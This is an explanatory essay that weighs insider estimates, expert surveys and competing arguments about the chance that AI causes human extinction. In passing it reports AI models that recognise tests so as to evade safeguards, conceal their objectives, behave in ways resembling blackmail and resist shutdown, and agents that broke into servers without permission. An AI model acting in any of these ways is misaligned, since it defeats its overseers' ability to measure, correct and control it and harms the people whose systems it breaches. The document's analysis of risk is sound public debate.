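| Hinton | Catastrophe caused by AI | Not given | 10% to 20% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat" | Not given | More than 50% |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |

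These people answered different questions, so an average of their figures would mean little. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcome Marks could consider similarly bad to extinction. Permanent disempowerment is one possible answer, and someone who includes it should give a higher probability than someone who counts only deaths.

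They are also not a representative sample, because they chose to speak publicly. Several have worked together or read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately. Marks's claim about senior staff would be more useful if somebody had surveyed the company confidentially.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to all such numbers. He argues that the public will mistake Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a fair criticism of the number's authority. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but Hubinger's estimate cannot be checked this way. But leaving the number out would not make the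 belief more reliable, and "meaningful risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 40% to another. Hubinger also described the figure as his personal view.

Insiders are more useful as witnesses to what current AI systems do. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other researchers can check this claim, and it is directly relevant to F, because a model that behaves well only during tests could get past safeguards that rely on those tests. Insiders also see models before the public does, so they may know sooner how fast AI is improving, but they have no special knowledge of whether humanity could survive a disaster.

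The attention Coxon received is not evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's similar warning in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about one million, whereas Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

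### What expert surveys measure

Surveys don't rely on the few people who decided to speak, but their questions often concern outcomes much less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

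The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical, affordable precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. The experts thought such precautions could greatly reduce the danger from competition, although the researchers did not specify which precautions they should imagine.

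None of these figures estimates the chance of extinction, because even a cyberattack that cost businesses $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The researchers note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Even 800 million deaths would leave about nine-tenths of humanity alive. The 24 percentages also cannot be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

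The sample also has limits. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and they may have been particularly concerned about the areas they rated. Most specialized in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasting. They also answered before the accidents of July 2026, so some might give higher figures now.

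The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about extinction itself. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave roughly a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, which is the estimate Saeri and colleagues cite. The median among "superforecasters", people who had predicted other events unusually well, was 0.38%. Their record on other events may not make their AI forecasts much more reliable, because they also gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The specialists gave it about 9%.

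Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. When they asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked a separate group for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so wording alone seems to have affected the answers a great deal. The 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is not comparable to these survey results, because Gan took it from another group's scenario.

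### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of extinction to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour large, established companies. Such warnings can make the companies' products sound powerful and therefore worth buying. Benthall observes that the warnings of September 2026 came as the companies were preparing to sell shares, though he acknowledges that many founders had held such fears for years.

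If the warnings were mainly meant to sell shares, Anthropic should have emphasised them in its prospectus. The company did warn of existential risks there, and Nolan notes it acknowledged that people within the organisation share the concern. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down to investors. Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, says executives also play it down to journalists, choosing sensible-sounding words in public while expressing fear in private.

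Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole, although it may affect when and how companies repeat them. This shows only that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport says he thinks they are sincere but wrong, and blames their mistake on a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

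People who dismiss the danger sometimes have a financial interest too. Companies that sell chips or AI services benefit if customers and politicians stay calm, and Gold builds AI infrastructure. But Newport has no formal ties to Silicon Valley, and he wants Congress to act against the companies. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a left-wing movement that hates and mocks the industry while refusing to take its technology seriously. It quotes the magazine n+1, which called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing. These critics are not trying to sell AI, although disliking an industry can distort judgement as much as having a financial stake in it.

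Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to minimise, because it wants customers to think its models are extraordinarily capable and investors to think they are under control. Anyone can find a motive for whatever the company says, so statements that others can check are more useful than motives.

### The case for alarm

The best argument for alarm combines the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents with what the companies admit. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Mills adds that AI models, including Anthropic's, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

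The companies are also making it harder to keep people in charge. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work" or introduce faults into the training of later models. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but it is still trying to build AI that improves itself. These admissions are against the company's interest and concern A as well as F.

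Even a small chance of extinction can justify alarm. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers used to dismiss the danger, partly because he thought AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says he is now uncertain and describes his earlier arguments as the kind that come to mind before a person has thought much about the subject. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

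That calculation requires some reason to think a particular measure would reduce the danger, because otherwise it would justify almost anything. Measures such as live monitoring of agents meet that condition easily. They address failures that have already happened and would be worth adopting even if AI could never kill everyone. Stopping all development would need a much stronger case, since it would also delay whatever benefits AI brings.

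### The case that extinction remains unproven

According to Newport, the accidents involved agents that had hacking tools and few restrictions, used models whose guardrails developers had removed, and ran for long periods without supervision. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents without such trouble, and he cites an OpenAI review of tens of millions of coding-agent records that found no severe incidents. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they could still do enormous harm.

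If Newport is right, companies could avoid much of the danger if they stopped making these agents more powerful. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI would lose almost no projected revenue by doing so. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on AI that builds better AI. The accidents are therefore evidence about systems the companies intend to keep developing, but not that those systems will be able to kill everyone. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

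Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a broader objection to the idea that superintelligence would quickly transform or destroy the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. Even if AI discovered drugs much faster, for example, patients would still wait years for clinical trials. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming anything like a separate species.

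On this argument, a very capable model would not automatically have the means to kill everyone. It would need laboratories, factories, money or people willing to help, and trying to get any of these would give somebody a chance to notice and intervene. Kapoor and colleagues want society to strengthen such defences instead of relying mainly on alignment. The argument's weakness is that regulations and habits slow down only those who respect them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without permission. Still, breaking into a server is much easier than disabling every defence that humanity could put up.

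They also question whether AI will soon be able to improve itself without people. In their view, AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but much less on open-ended ones. When frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat these tests as models improve, which should help narrow the disagreement about A. If reviewers start accepting the agents' work, the case for a low A will weaken. If agents master everything a computer can check but keep failing at open-ended research, Hubinger and others who expect superintelligence soon will have a reason to lower their estimates.
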